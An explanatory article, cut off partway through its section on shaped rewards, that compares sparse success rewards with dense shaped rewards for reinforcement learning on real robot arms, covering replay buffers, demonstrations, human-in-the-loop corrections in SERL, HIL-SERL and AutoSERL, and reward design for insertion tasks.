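# Sparse success rewards and dense shaped rewards for reinforcement learning on physical robots

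## What are sparse and dense rewards, and how does a robot learn from them?

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot acts and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to collect more reward in later attempts. Robots have learned to walk, fly, grasp and assemble parts this way. The reward defines the task for the algorithm, so engineers have to decide what to reward and when. A sparse reward comes only when the task succeeds, usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives feedback at most time steps, for example based on how close the robot is to its goal.

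Both kinds of reward are common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorted published systems by reward type. It listed about twice as many manipulation papers under dense rewards as under sparse ones, and all but one of the locomotion papers under dense rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that many recent robotics papers rely on sparse rewards alone, while other groups put a lot of work into getting denser ones.

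### One task, two rewards

Consider a robot arm that holds a USB plug and has to push it into a socket. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a real arm on this task with each kind of reward. For the sparse version they checked whether the USB connection was live:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the plug makes electrical contact} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

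The simplest dense reward for the same task is the negative distance to the goal,

$$r_t = -\lVert x_t - x^* \rVert$$

where $x_t$ is the plug's position at step $t$ and $x^*$ is its position when fully inserted. The arm in this experiment started 5 cm above the goal. Measured in metres, its first dense reward would be −0.05, and a move 1 cm closer would raise that to −0.04. The sparse reward would be 0 both times, and would stay at 0 until the contacts met. The dense reward that Schoettler and colleagues actually used was more elaborate. It included a second distance term and a term for vertical force, which penalised pressing down before insertion and rewarded it afterwards.

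The *state* is what the robot observes at a given moment. In the sparse USB experiment it was the position of the arm's end and the vertical force on it; many other systems add camera images. An *action* is a command, here a small movement of the gripper, sent up to ten times a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, nowadays usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, from reset to success, failure or time limit. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

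$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

With the sparse reward, this sum shrinks to a single term. The return is $\gamma^T$ if the plug goes in at step $T$ and 0 if it never does. A policy can therefore raise its return by succeeding more often or sooner. How much speed matters depends on $\gamma$ and the number of steps. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on charger insertion, Ethernet insertion and two other precise tasks at 50 control steps per second. The difficult phase of each task typically lasted 250 to 1,000 steps. At an illustrative $\gamma$ of 0.99, a success 250 steps away is worth 0.08 now, and one 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004. At 0.998, the values are 0.61 and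 0.14. With the distance reward, every step adds a term, so the return depends on the plug's whole path.

### How the robot learns from stored attempts

Most of the insertion systems discussed here use an off-policy actor-critic method. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* is a second network, written $Q(s,a)$, that estimates the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard version of the loop, which runs as follows.

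1. The actor picks an action, with some random noise added so that the robot tries new things. The computer stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state together as one *transition* in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. The learning program draws a batch of old transitions from the buffer.
3. For each transition it computes a target for the critic, $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi(s'))$: the reward received, plus the discounted value of carrying on from the next state $s'$ with the current policy $\pi$. $Q'$ is a lagged copy of the critic, which stops the targets from shifting at every update. The program then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $y$.
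4. It adjusts the actor so that the actor's choices score higher with the critic, and the loop starts again.

When an episode really ends, there is no next state to value, so the target is just $r$. A time limit is different because the robot could have continued. *eRLT* (2026), a system for inserting USB plugs and ribbon cables, therefore has the operator close each real attempt by labeling it a success, failure or truncation. The system treats success and failure as endings and records truncation separately.

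Suppose the plug first goes in at step 30. With the sparse reward, the last transition gets a target of 1. Once the critic has learned that, the transition before it gets a target of about $\gamma$ and the one before that about $\gamma^2$, so the value of success spreads backwards through the attempt. Vecerik and colleagues sped up this spread by also training on sums of several consecutive real rewards, which move the value of a success back several steps at once. Until a success enters the buffer, every sparse reward in it is zero, whereas the distance reward distinguishes good moves from bad ones even in the first batch.

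The critic's target depends on what followed an action, regardless of who chose it. This makes the method off-policy, so the buffer can hold demonstrations, which are recorded runs in which a person guides the robot through the task. On-policy methods update only on data from the current policy, which is slow when each attempt takes real time. Vecerik and colleagues loaded their demonstrations before training, kept them permanently, and made 40 learning updates for every step the robot took. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, fills half of each batch with earlier data such as demonstrations and half with the robot's own attempts. One process drives the arm while another trains the networks, so the arm can keep a steady control rate during the calculations.

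Its successor, HIL-SERL, adds interventions, moments when a person takes over and corrects the robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, store the corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own data. Xu and colleagues start with a large pretrained model that maps images and instructions to movements. They fill the buffer with that model's attempts before the small actor takes over, so the critic has data to learn from at the start.

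### Sparse, hand-written and true are different properties

"Sparse" and "dense" describe how often a reward is informative. Whether the reward matches the real goal and who or what wrote it are separate questions, though people often use "sparse" to mean simple and trustworthy, and "dense" to mean hand-tuned and a little suspect.

A reward can be non-zero at every step and still be sparse in the sense that matters. Take a reward of −1 per step until the task is done. A step towards the socket costs exactly as much as a step away from it. If the attempt succeeds at step $T$, the return is

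$$-\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is a constant, and the second is the return from the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, multiplied by a constant. The two rewards therefore rank policies identically, as long as an attempt that never succeeds keeps receiving −1 forever. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026), a study that trains its policy in simulation, uses a constant penalty of this kind and describes its reward as strictly sparse. A robot could escape the constant penalty by crashing and ending the episode, so the paper sets a crash penalty large enough that continuing forever, at a total penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ (100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99), is still preferable.

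A dense reward can measure the task itself or only a stand-in for it. When a walking robot is told to hold a certain speed, the error in its speed measures the task directly and is available at every step; Tang and colleagues give this as an example of a naturally dense reward. The distance from plug to socket is only a stand-in. A plug resting on the rim 5 mm short of its final position scores −0.005, close to the maximum, but carries no current. Sparse rewards can be stand-ins too. Vecerik and colleagues gave a reward of +10 when the tip of the part came within a small tolerance of its goal position, which is very nearly insertion but still measures only position.

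Trained models now produce both sparse and dense rewards. HIL-SERL's sparse reward comes from an image classifier trained separately for each task. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate from camera images how much of a task is done, then adds the discounted change in that estimate to the sparse task reward, a form known as potential-based shaping. Earlier, *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2020) separated the designer's sparse goal reward from a dense reward that the robot learns for itself.

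| Reward | Informative | Relation to the goal | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical contact (Schoettler and colleagues) | At success | The goal itself | A person |
| Part within tolerance (Vecerik and colleagues) | At success | Close stand-in | A person |
| Image classifier in HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | At success | Close stand-in | A trained model |
| Distance and force (Schoettler and colleagues) | Every step | Stand-in | A person |
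| Error in walking speed (Tang and colleagues) | Every step | The goal itself | A person |
| Change in estimated progress (Nie and colleagues) | Most steps | Guide added to a success reward | A trained model |

The same kind of classifier can produce a sparse or a dense reward. HIL-SERL turns the classifier's output into a yes or a no. The classifier option in SERL instead uses the logarithm of the estimated probability of success as the reward, which can change from one image to the next long before the task is done.

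Many rewards used in practice combine a sparse reward with other terms. HIL-SERL adds a small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping, to discourage needless opening and closing. Its reward can still reasonably be called sparse, because the penalty carries no information about where the socket is. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) combines a sparse task reward with a shaping reward for grasping, and its critic estimates the two separately, with one output for each. A single system can also use different rewards for different tasks. *BEE* (2026) trains a real robot with a sparse reward for charging a phone and hanging a snack, but for aligning a cloth it uses a dense reward, the gain in alignment between the cloth and its target area.

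### What changes on a physical robot

A simulator can generate large amounts of practice, reset the scene instantly and report the exact position of every object. A real robot has none of these advantages, and choosing a reward partly means choosing which of them to spend effort providing.

The most obvious difficulty is the time training takes. Xu and colleagues trained for 400 to 1,000 episodes per task, which came to between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, excluding resets and other overhead. The overhead is large. At one point in their Ethernet experiment, they had spent about 40 minutes collecting 5 minutes of data on the critical part of the task.

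Much of that is spent on resets. After each success, somebody or something has to pull the plug out again, and Luo and colleagues point out in the SERL paper that engineers must somehow automate this mechanical operation. For moving an object between two bins, they trained a second policy just to bring the object back. Resets can even affect what counts as success. In HIL-SERL's memory-card task, the card has to be fully in its slot without triggering the lock, because a locked card is harder to remove.

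Wear can also make a task easier. Schoettler and colleagues found that their USB adapter grew smoother with use and became easier to insert, so they replaced it periodically. Without replacements, some of the policy's apparent improvement could have come from wear.

A distance reward also requires measuring the positions of both the plug and the socket at every step. Vecerik and colleagues fixed a plastic clip rigidly to the gripper, so that the robot's joint angles gave the position of the clip's tips, and supplied the socket's position in advance. If a part can slip in the gripper, joint angles are not enough and the system needs some form of vision, which introduces error. In a simulated study, *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained a network to locate a block from a single camera, and its estimates were off by about 1.4 cm on average.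 Schoettler and colleagues saw consistent failures on real connectors from errors as small as 1 mm, so a distance reward based on estimates as rough as the network's could not guide the last part of an insertion.

Sparse rewards largely avoid this problem, according to the 2020 study, because such noise hardly affects a check on whether the task is complete. That holds if the check has its own sensor. Vecerik and colleagues' tolerance check uses the same position measurements as their distance reward, so it saves the work of designing a dense reward but needs the same equipment. Some dense rewards need no position measurements. In another experiment, Schoettler and colleagues gave the robot a photograph of the finished insertion and used the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the current camera image as the reward.

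A sparse reward needs only a success signal. Electrical contact is the most direct source, but it is not always available. Of the three connectors in the 2019 experiments, only the USB plug allowed automatic detection. A position check works when the gripper holds the part firmly, and SERL used one for inserting components into a circuit board. Where neither is practical, an image classifier can detect success. For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues typically collected 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples per task, which took about five minutes, and the resulting classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. A policy can learn to exploit the remaining errors. Finally, a person can watch each attempt and label it. Xu and colleagues did this throughout, and they name the need for these labels as one reason their method cannot run on its own.

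## Why does a sparse reward stall learning, and how do demonstrations help?

A robot trained on a sparse reward learns nothing from that reward until its first success, and early in training a success comes only by luck. A rough calculation gives the price. Suppose that random behaviour completes the task once in 1,000 episodes, and that an episode with its reset takes 15 seconds. The first success then takes 1,000 episodes on average, which is 15,000 seconds or about 4 hours. Some runs will be unluckier. The chance of no success in $n$ episodes is $0.999^n$, and it falls to 5% at

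$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994$$

A lab that wants to be 95% sure of one success therefore has to set aside about 12.5 hours. A simulation can shorten this wait by running thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, but a physical lab often has only one or two arms.

Longer tasks make the odds much worse. Suppose a task has three parts (reach the socket, line up the plug, push it in) and random behaviour gets each part right one time in ten. All three go right once in 1,000 attempts. If the robot also has to pick up the plug first, at the same odds, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the average wait grows to about 42 hours. A fifth part would bring the wait to 17 days. More generally, *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) states that the difficulty of finding a reward grows exponentially with the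 length of the task and the number of dimensions in which the robot can move.

Sparse rewards stall learning on real robots too. When Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on three tasks without any human help, it succeeded in 0% of trials on each. Kim, Saha and colleagues report the same problem in *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, where a low-cost hobby arm had to pick up a cube. For most of the training, the arm earned no reward unless a person stepped in, and it spent much of its time exploring empty space. The team then confined the gripper to a small region around the cube and had a working policy in about 40 minutes. Halving the allowed range in each of three directions cuts the volume to search by a factor of eight. Kim and colleagues found that the settings in HIL-SERL's own demos keep the gripper inside a box of about 6 by 7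 by 8 cm and start it about 6 cm from the target. Choices like these partly explain the short training times on real robots.

### How one success spreads through the critic

A sparse reward still slows learning after the first success, because that success has to affect the robot's earlier decisions, and one-step targets pass its value back only one step at a time.

Suppose the success came at step 30, the buffer holds 10,000 transitions, and each update uses a batch of 256. Any particular transition is then sampled about once in 39 updates. The critic has to learn the value of the last transition before it can learn the value of the one before it, so working back through all 30 takes roughly 30 × 39, or about 1,200, updates. This is a rough estimate, because a neural network learns faster by generalising between similar states but slower because each update moves it only part of the way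 to its target.

One way to go faster is to make more updates per robot step. At ten steps a second, 1,200 updates take two minutes of robot time with one update per step, but only three seconds (30 steps) with the 40 updates per step that Vecerik and colleagues used, if the computer can keep up. Another way is to use multi-step returns. With ten-step returns, the value of the success needs about 120 updates instead of 1,200. However, those ten steps contain actions chosen by an older policy or by a person, so the target reflects what happened after those actions, which may differ from what the current policy would achieve. Vecerik and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture of one-step and multi-step targets.

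Wilcox, Dedieu and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Augmented Actor-Critic for Sparse Reward Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the multi-step idea to the end of the episode. For every transition, they computed both the ordinary one-step target and the actual return over the rest of the episode, and trained the critic on whichever was larger. In a successful demonstration, a state 30 steps before the end gets its full discounted value immediately. In a failed attempt, the actual return is usually too low, since a better policy might have recovered, so the critic uses the one-step target instead. Taking the larger of two noisy estimates biases the critic's estimates upwards, which Wilcox and colleagues wanted early in training because it draws the policy towards the demonstrated route. In simulation, the change made learning more efficient for six existing algorithms across five tasks.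 Without demonstrations, two standard algorithms had made little or no progress on those tasks.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

With demonstrations, learning does not have to wait for the robot's first success. Twenty ten-second demonstrations take a little over three minutes, plus resets, and each ends in a reward.

The 2017 algorithm of Vecerik and colleagues, called DDPGfD (deep deterministic policy gradient from demonstrations), is an early version of this recipe for robots. A person moved one arm by hand, and a second arm copied it and performed the task. The team recorded 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time per task. The learning program drew from the mixture of these permanent entries and the robot's own attempts by priority. It chose transition $i$ with a probability proportional to $p_i^{0.3}$, where

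$$p_i = \delta_i^2 + \lambda\,\lvert\nabla_a Q(s_i,a_i)\rvert^2 + \epsilon + \epsilon_D$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the critic's most recent error on that transition. The second term is large where a small change in the action would change the critic's estimate a lot, which means the actor has room to improve. The constant $\epsilon$ gives every transition some chance of being sampled, and $\epsilon_D$ is a bonus that only demonstration transitions receive. A newly found success has a large error, since its target is 10 and the critic's estimate is still close to 0, so the program samples it often. The exponent limits this effect, so a transition with 1,000 times the priority is sampled only about eight times as often.

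In a simulated clip-insertion task, DDPGfD could learn from a single demonstration. Vecerik and colleagues found this surprising because a demonstration contains only one rewarded transition. The result makes more sense given that the other two dozen transitions form a connected path to the reward, so the critic can work backwards from the reward and assign a value to every state along the path. More demonstrations helped, with diminishing returns at 50 to 100. DDPGfD also learned to insert the clip on a real arm, and learned faster than the underlying algorithm with a shaped reward, although the real-robot curves come from only two runs.

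Nair and colleagues found that training a policy to copy demonstrations and then training it further with reinforcement learning did no better than copying alone on simulated block stacking. Copying trains the actor but not the critic, so the first reinforcement-learning updates rely on the critic's meaningless estimates and wipe out what the actor had learned. Their method instead kept the demonstrations in a second buffer and added a copying term to the actor's training throughout. The term applied only in states where the critic rated the demonstrated action above the actor's own choice, so its influence faded as the policy improved. With 100 demonstrations and a reward only for the finished stack, the simulated arm stacked three blocks in 99% of attempts, against 1% for copying alone. With four blocks and the same kind of reward, it succeeded in only 1% of attempts. Demonstrations made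 exploration much easier, but it still became harder as the task got longer.

Later work showed that the copying term is often unnecessary. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLPD, the algorithm underneath both SERL and HIL-SERL. RLPD uses no imitation or pretraining, and SERL's half-and-half batches of earlier and new data come from it. Reserving a fixed share of each batch for demonstrations makes rewarded transitions appear more often when successes are rare. If a robot has 20 successful demonstrations of 100 steps each and has collected 50,000 transitions without a success, a batch of 256 drawn evenly from all the data would contain a rewarded transition about one time in ten. With half the batch reserved for demonstrations, it would contain 1.3 rewarded transitions on average. In simulated tests, results did not depend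 strongly on the exact share, and 50% was the best compromise.

RLPD also deals with a failure of the critic that earlier data can cause. To compute a target, the learning program needs the value of the action that the current policy would take in a stored state. If the buffer contains nothing like that action, the critic's estimate is a guess. The actor is trained to pick actions with high estimates, so it favours guesses that are too high, and these errors feed into later targets until the values run away. Ball and colleagues put layer normalisation in the critic, a step that rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size. The estimate can then never exceed the size of the last layer's weights $w$:

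$$\lvert Q(s,a)\rvert \le \lVert w\rVert$$

The bound applies even to actions far from any data, and it leaves the robot free to try them. RLPD also uses an ensemble of ten critics and many updates per step. In simulated hand-manipulation tasks with sparse rewards and only 22 human demonstrations, RLPD beat earlier methods, which had used the full data. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the tasks.

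SERL applied the method to real robot arms. Luo and colleagues gave it 20 demonstrations per task and no help after that. Training took 20 minutes for inserting a component into a circuit board, 31 for routing a cable through a clip, and 105 for moving an object between bins, which required two policies. Each task ended with 100 successes in 100 trials. Policies that only copied people, even with 100 demonstrations, succeeded a tenth as often at circuit-board insertion and a fifth as often at cable routing. Researchers at the University of Washington then installed SERL on their own robot in under three hours. After 19 minutes of training, it inserted a 3D-printed peg in 100 out of 100 trials. Few results in this field have been repeated at a second institution, so this one deserves some weight, although the tasks are short and start close to the goal.

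### Corrections during training

Demonstrations cover the states that a skilled person passes through. A half-trained policy soon reaches other states, such as one where a memory card is tilted in the gripper, and no demonstration shows how to recover from them. HIL-SERL's interventions add data from those states. When the robot is stuck or heading toward a bad state, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse, steers it back and returns control to the policy.

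In Luo and colleagues' procedure, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations once the task's success classifier is ready. The operator intervenes often and at length early in training, then only briefly, until no steps are human-controlled. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved fastest when the operator made specific corrections and let it explore freely in between.

They trained this system on single-arm and two-arm tasks, including inserting a memory card and a solid-state drive, plugging in and clipping a USB cable, assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a car dashboard panel, flipping an object in a pan, and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Each policy reached 100% success over 100 trials. Training mostly took 1 to 2.5 hours, including resets and pauses, but threading a timing belt over two pulleys with two arms took six. For most tasks, they compared the result with a policy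 that learned by copying, given a matching number of episodes and corrections. The copying policies averaged 49.7% success across all tasks and 2% on the timing belt. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt against 9.6, because the discount factor favours speed, whereas copying doesn't train a policy to be faster than the person it copies.

Luo and colleagues then removed the human input in stages on three of the tasks:

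| Task | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-card insertion | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Dashboard assembly | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Object flipping | 0% | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, the dashboard policy never succeeded even with around ten times the usual number of demonstrations, so corrections provided something that more demonstrations could not. Demonstrations were sufficient for object flipping, which is one quick movement with little to correct along the way. Luo and colleagues likewise relied on demonstrations for the Jenga task, using 30 of them and no corrections, because a person cannot usefully take the controls in the middle of a whip stroke.

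The paper gives three reasons for not using a shaped reward: it has to be designed afresh for each task, the design takes a lot of time, and for some complex tasks it is not feasible. The timing belt is a good example of the last reason, because the belt bends unpredictably while two arms move it and the tensioner, and no single distance measures how close it is to being fitted. These are reasons of convenience, however. The paper contains no run with a shaped reward, so it doesn't show whether shaping would have been slower or less reliable on the tasks where it was possible.

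Other groups have reported lower success rates with HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five tasks with a different arm. It averaged 58% success, with only 10% on the hardest task, an assembly, and a person controlled 47% of all steps. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured 81% success on another five tasks, with a person controlling 34% of steps. Both papers used HIL-SERL as the baseline for a new method, and they share a senior author, so their results are not independent. Training in the first was also fairly short, at 81 minutes on average. Still, the gap between 58% and 100% suggests that HIL-SERL's results depend on careful engineering and probably on a practised operator.

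### Automating the corrections

Continuous supervision is tedious, and several 2026 systems try to do without it. Of these, AutoSERL needs the least human data. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, looked at when people step in during HIL-SERL training. They listed three cases: the policy hovers around one spot, the policy keeps moving away from the target because of a bad value estimate, or an obstacle is in the way. They added a fourth, in which a part gets stuck against the target. They then wrote geometric rules to handle these cases, using a single recorded demonstration as the reference.

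The main rule uses a window that slides forward along the demonstrated path, one point per time step. At each step, the program finds the point in the window closest to the gripper. If that point is more than 2 cm away, the program moves the gripper to within 5 mm of it. It skips the correction if the point lies behind the robot, at an angle of more than 90° to the direction of the path, so that it never pulls the robot back to a part of the path it has already covered. Because the window keeps advancing, a robot that hovers in one place soon falls behind, and the program moves it forward.

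Under a second rule, if the robot jams, making almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. Under a third rule, once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten corrections, the program switches all corrections off, and the policy continues on the sparse reward alone.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six real tasks: two insertions, three that involved hanging an object on a hook, and one that involved opening a drawer. With the corrections switched off for evaluation, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 episodes on each task. SERL, with 20 demonstrations and the same training time, scored between 0 and 20 out of 50. That time was only eight minutes for the insertions, less than half of what SERL needed for circuit boards in its own paper, so the comparison measures speed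 more than final ability. HIL-SERL is a stronger baseline than SERL. The table gives the shortest training time at which each system reached 50 out of 50.

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | 8 | 6 |
| Plug insertion | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

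The parts were always in the same position in these runs, which suits a method built around one fixed path. In a separate plug-insertion test that varied the starting position by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still learned faster than SERL. In tests that removed one rule at a time, AutoSERL without the rule for jams did worse than plain SERL, because the path-following rule could push the robot into a near-failure and leave it there. Without the rule that ends the help, drawer opening improved up to about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues state that one path contains too little information for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

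Deng and colleagues' UniIntervene covers a wider range of failures by learning from earlier attempts. It estimates from camera images whether the current attempt is gaining value, and takes over when the estimate has stagnated for a while. It then steers the robot towards a promising state retrieved from a memory of past recoveries. Adding it to HIL-SERL cut the human share of steps from 34% to 15%. Success rose from 81% to 88%, but that gap could easily be chance with 100 evaluation episodes for each method.

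### What the human help costs

For one HIL-SERL task, recording the demonstrations takes three to five minutes plus resets, and collecting the classifier images takes another five. Supervision takes much longer, because someone has to watch for the whole 1 to 2.5 hours of training, ready to step in, and on some tasks also has to reset the parts by hand. Steering the robot can take up much of that time. In the HIL-SERL runs by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the shares of human control and the training times imply roughly 40 minutes of steering per task, and about 80 for the assembly.

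| System | Demonstrations | Corrections | Success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPGfD (Vecerik and colleagues) | 100 | None | Position check |
| SERL (Luo and colleagues) | 20 | None | Position check or image classifier |
| HIL-SERL (Luo and colleagues) | 20–30 | By a person, decreasing over time | Image classifier |
| AutoSERL (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | 1 | Automatic | Labels by a person |

AutoSERL uses a single demonstration, but a person still labels every success and picks the two points on the path that define the recovery. All of these systems need human effort, divided differently among recording, watching, labelling and programming. A shaped reward shifts that effort to design and measurement.

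For simple tasks, reinforcement learning may not produce a better policy than copying demonstrations. Kim and colleagues thought that two hours of recording demonstrations for a copying policy would have given about the same performance as their two hours of reinforcement learning, though they found giving corrections less tiring than recording whole demonstrations. This is one team's impression from using one cheap arm, and they report no success rates.

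### Do interventions act as hidden dense guidance?

HIL-SERL's reward is sparse, but human interventions make the robot's overall training signal much richer. A person who controls a third or half of all steps is continuously judging progress and turning that judgement into actions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), interventions affect where the robot collects data, which corrective actions it carries out, and how the resulting transitions influence learning. Each of these can give the robot information long before it completes the task.

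AutoSERL is the clearest case. Its main rule is based on the distance between the gripper and a demonstrated path. An engineer could have written that distance into a dense reward, but AutoSERL uses it to move the arm instead. The critic still receives only zeros and ones, though the zeros now come from attempts that the rule has kept near the path.

Other methods turn interventions into reward openly. *RLIF* (2023) drops the task reward altogether and trains the robot to avoid being interrupted, with a negative reward whenever the expert takes over. *Res-HIL* (2026) keeps the sparse task reward and subtracts a penalty from the last $I$ transitions before each takeover:

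$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $I = 3$ (numbers chosen for illustration), the last three steps before the takeover lose 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, in that order. This penalty is a shaping term based on a person's judgement instead of a distance. As with other shaping terms, the robot could learn to optimize it at the expense of the task. *Res-HIL* therefore limits the total penalty in episodes with many takeovers, so that avoiding interruptions never counts for more than finishing the task.

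Such a penalty is useful because a bad move can otherwise get credit for a success that followed a human takeover. Suppose the robot drifts off course, a person takes over, and the attempt succeeds 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, the move that caused the takeover can end up with a value of about 0.54, nearly as high as that of a move that led to success. Luo and colleagues warn operators that long interventions that regularly end in success make the critic overestimate values, especially early on, and can destabilise training. PACT, a system from Liu, Liu and colleagues, finds the faulty stretch before a takeover and lowers its targets. A small progress model, trained on the demonstrations, marks where progress went backwards. If the critic rates the policy's action above the human's at the moment of takeover, PACT subtracts the difference from the targets of the marked steps,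 with the largest corrections at the end of the stretch. It also trains the actor directly to copy the human's action. Average success rose from HIL-SERL's 58% to 82.5%, and the human share of steps fell from 47% to 32%. So a system with a sparse reward worked much better once it also used a learned measure of progress, although part of the gain may come from the added copying.

Unlike a dense reward, guidance through interventions can fade out as the policy improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the human share of steps fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end. After that, little besides the sparse reward guides the policy, and it can leave the demonstrated route. AutoSERL learned plug insertion from a deliberately poor 99-step demonstration and ended up doing it in 54 steps. A distance-to-path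 reward would have kept rewarding the robot for staying near the slow path unless someone removed it in time. Old corrections remain in the buffer as examples of what happened, but they don't change the definition of success.

The quality of the guidance depends on the person giving it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) argues that copying the human works better in states where people correct reliably, and that following a well-trained critic works better elsewhere, so its method balances the two. *ReF-HIL* (2026) makes a similar choice for each action. If the policy's action is far from anything a person would do in that state, the update pulls it towards a human reference action. Once it is close, the critic guides the update. Because people correct inconsistently, *GAINS* (2026) trains the critic to predict a range of possible returns instead of one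 average. The robot then prefers actions whose bad outcomes are still acceptable. On two real tasks, its policies needed fewer steps than the human demonstrations.

For the most part, human interventions give dense guidance through the data while the reward stays sparse. Comparing a sparse reward plus an attentive operator with a dense reward and no operator would therefore measure the effect of the operator's help as well as the reward. A fair test of the two reward types would give both the same human help.

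### Remedies without demonstrations

The simplest alternative is to start near the goal. If the robot begins with the part already in its gripper, a few centimetres from the socket, it skips several steps it would be unlikely to complete by chance. Nair and colleagues describe a simulated example from the original work on hindsight relabelling. The arm began half of its practice attempts with the block already in its grasp, and picking and placing became the easiest of three tasks. Without that head start, the same method never solved it. Nair and colleagues started some episodes from states in the middle of a demonstration. This raised success at stacking four simulated blocks from 1% to 54%, though with only two training runs per method. It made three-block stacking slightly worse, since the robot practised the later stages at the expense of the earlier ones. A simulator can start from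 any such state, but on a real robot somebody has to put the blocks in place.

Hindsight relabelling lets the policy learn from failed attempts. The policy receives the goal as an extra input, such as a target position for a block. After each attempt, the program stores the episode twice, once with the intended goal and once with the block's final position as the goal. The second copy counts as a success, so the critic has rewards to learn from even if the robot has never reached an intended goal. In Nair and colleagues' simulations, this was enough for pushing a block and sliding a puck, although demonstrations made learning two to four times faster. Relabelling alone failed at stacking because random movements almost never produce a grasp, and if the block never leaves the table, every relabelled goal is on the table too. Relabelling was still useful alongside demonstrations, since their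 own method, which uses both, never stacked three blocks with relabelling switched off.

Relabelling suits insertion poorly for the same reason. Failed attempts end outside the socket, so relabelling them teaches the robot to reach those points. Relabelling also needs a reward that can be computed for any goal. This is easy with measured positions, but a classifier trained to recognise an inserted plug cannot be used to check whether a plug has reached a goal 3 cm to the left of the socket.

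With auxiliary tasks, the robot also practises simpler goals, such as touching or lifting the part, each with its own sparse reward. All attempts go into a shared buffer. The robot often touches the part by accident, so the first rewards come early, and it collects more data in places where the main task can succeed. Somebody has to choose these simpler goals and build a detector for each.

On real robots, none of these methods has replaced the human operator. *E2HiL* (2026) notes that autonomous exploration and reset-free learning were meant to reduce human effort, but often lengthened training so much that few groups adopted them. A good dense reward can sometimes make demonstrations unnecessary. *Mash, Spread, Slice! Learning to Manipulate Object States via Visual Spatial Progress* (2025) built on SERL but used no demonstrations. It used camera images to measure the area of food that the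 robot had newly mashed, spread or sliced at each step, and rewarded the robot for that area. The robot earned a further reward once more than 95% was done. Almost any contact with the food changes some of it, so the robot earns rewards from the start. When a plug misses its socket, there is no visible change that could be measured as progress, so an engineer who wants a dense reward for that task has to construct one.

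## How is a dense reward built, and when does it preserve the task?

The simplest dense reward, negative distance to the goal, gives the same credit for every centimetre gained, whether the gripper is across the table or just above the part. Engineers can bend it into a curve that puts most of the signal near the goal. In their simulated study of noisy camera estimates, Luo and colleagues rewarded an arm for reaching a block with

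$$r = 1 - \tanh(10\,d)$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to block. This reward stays between 0 and 1. Moving from 30 cm to 29 cm raises it by about 0.001, and moving from 5 cm to 4 cm raises it by 0.08. Within 3 cm, it jumps to 1.

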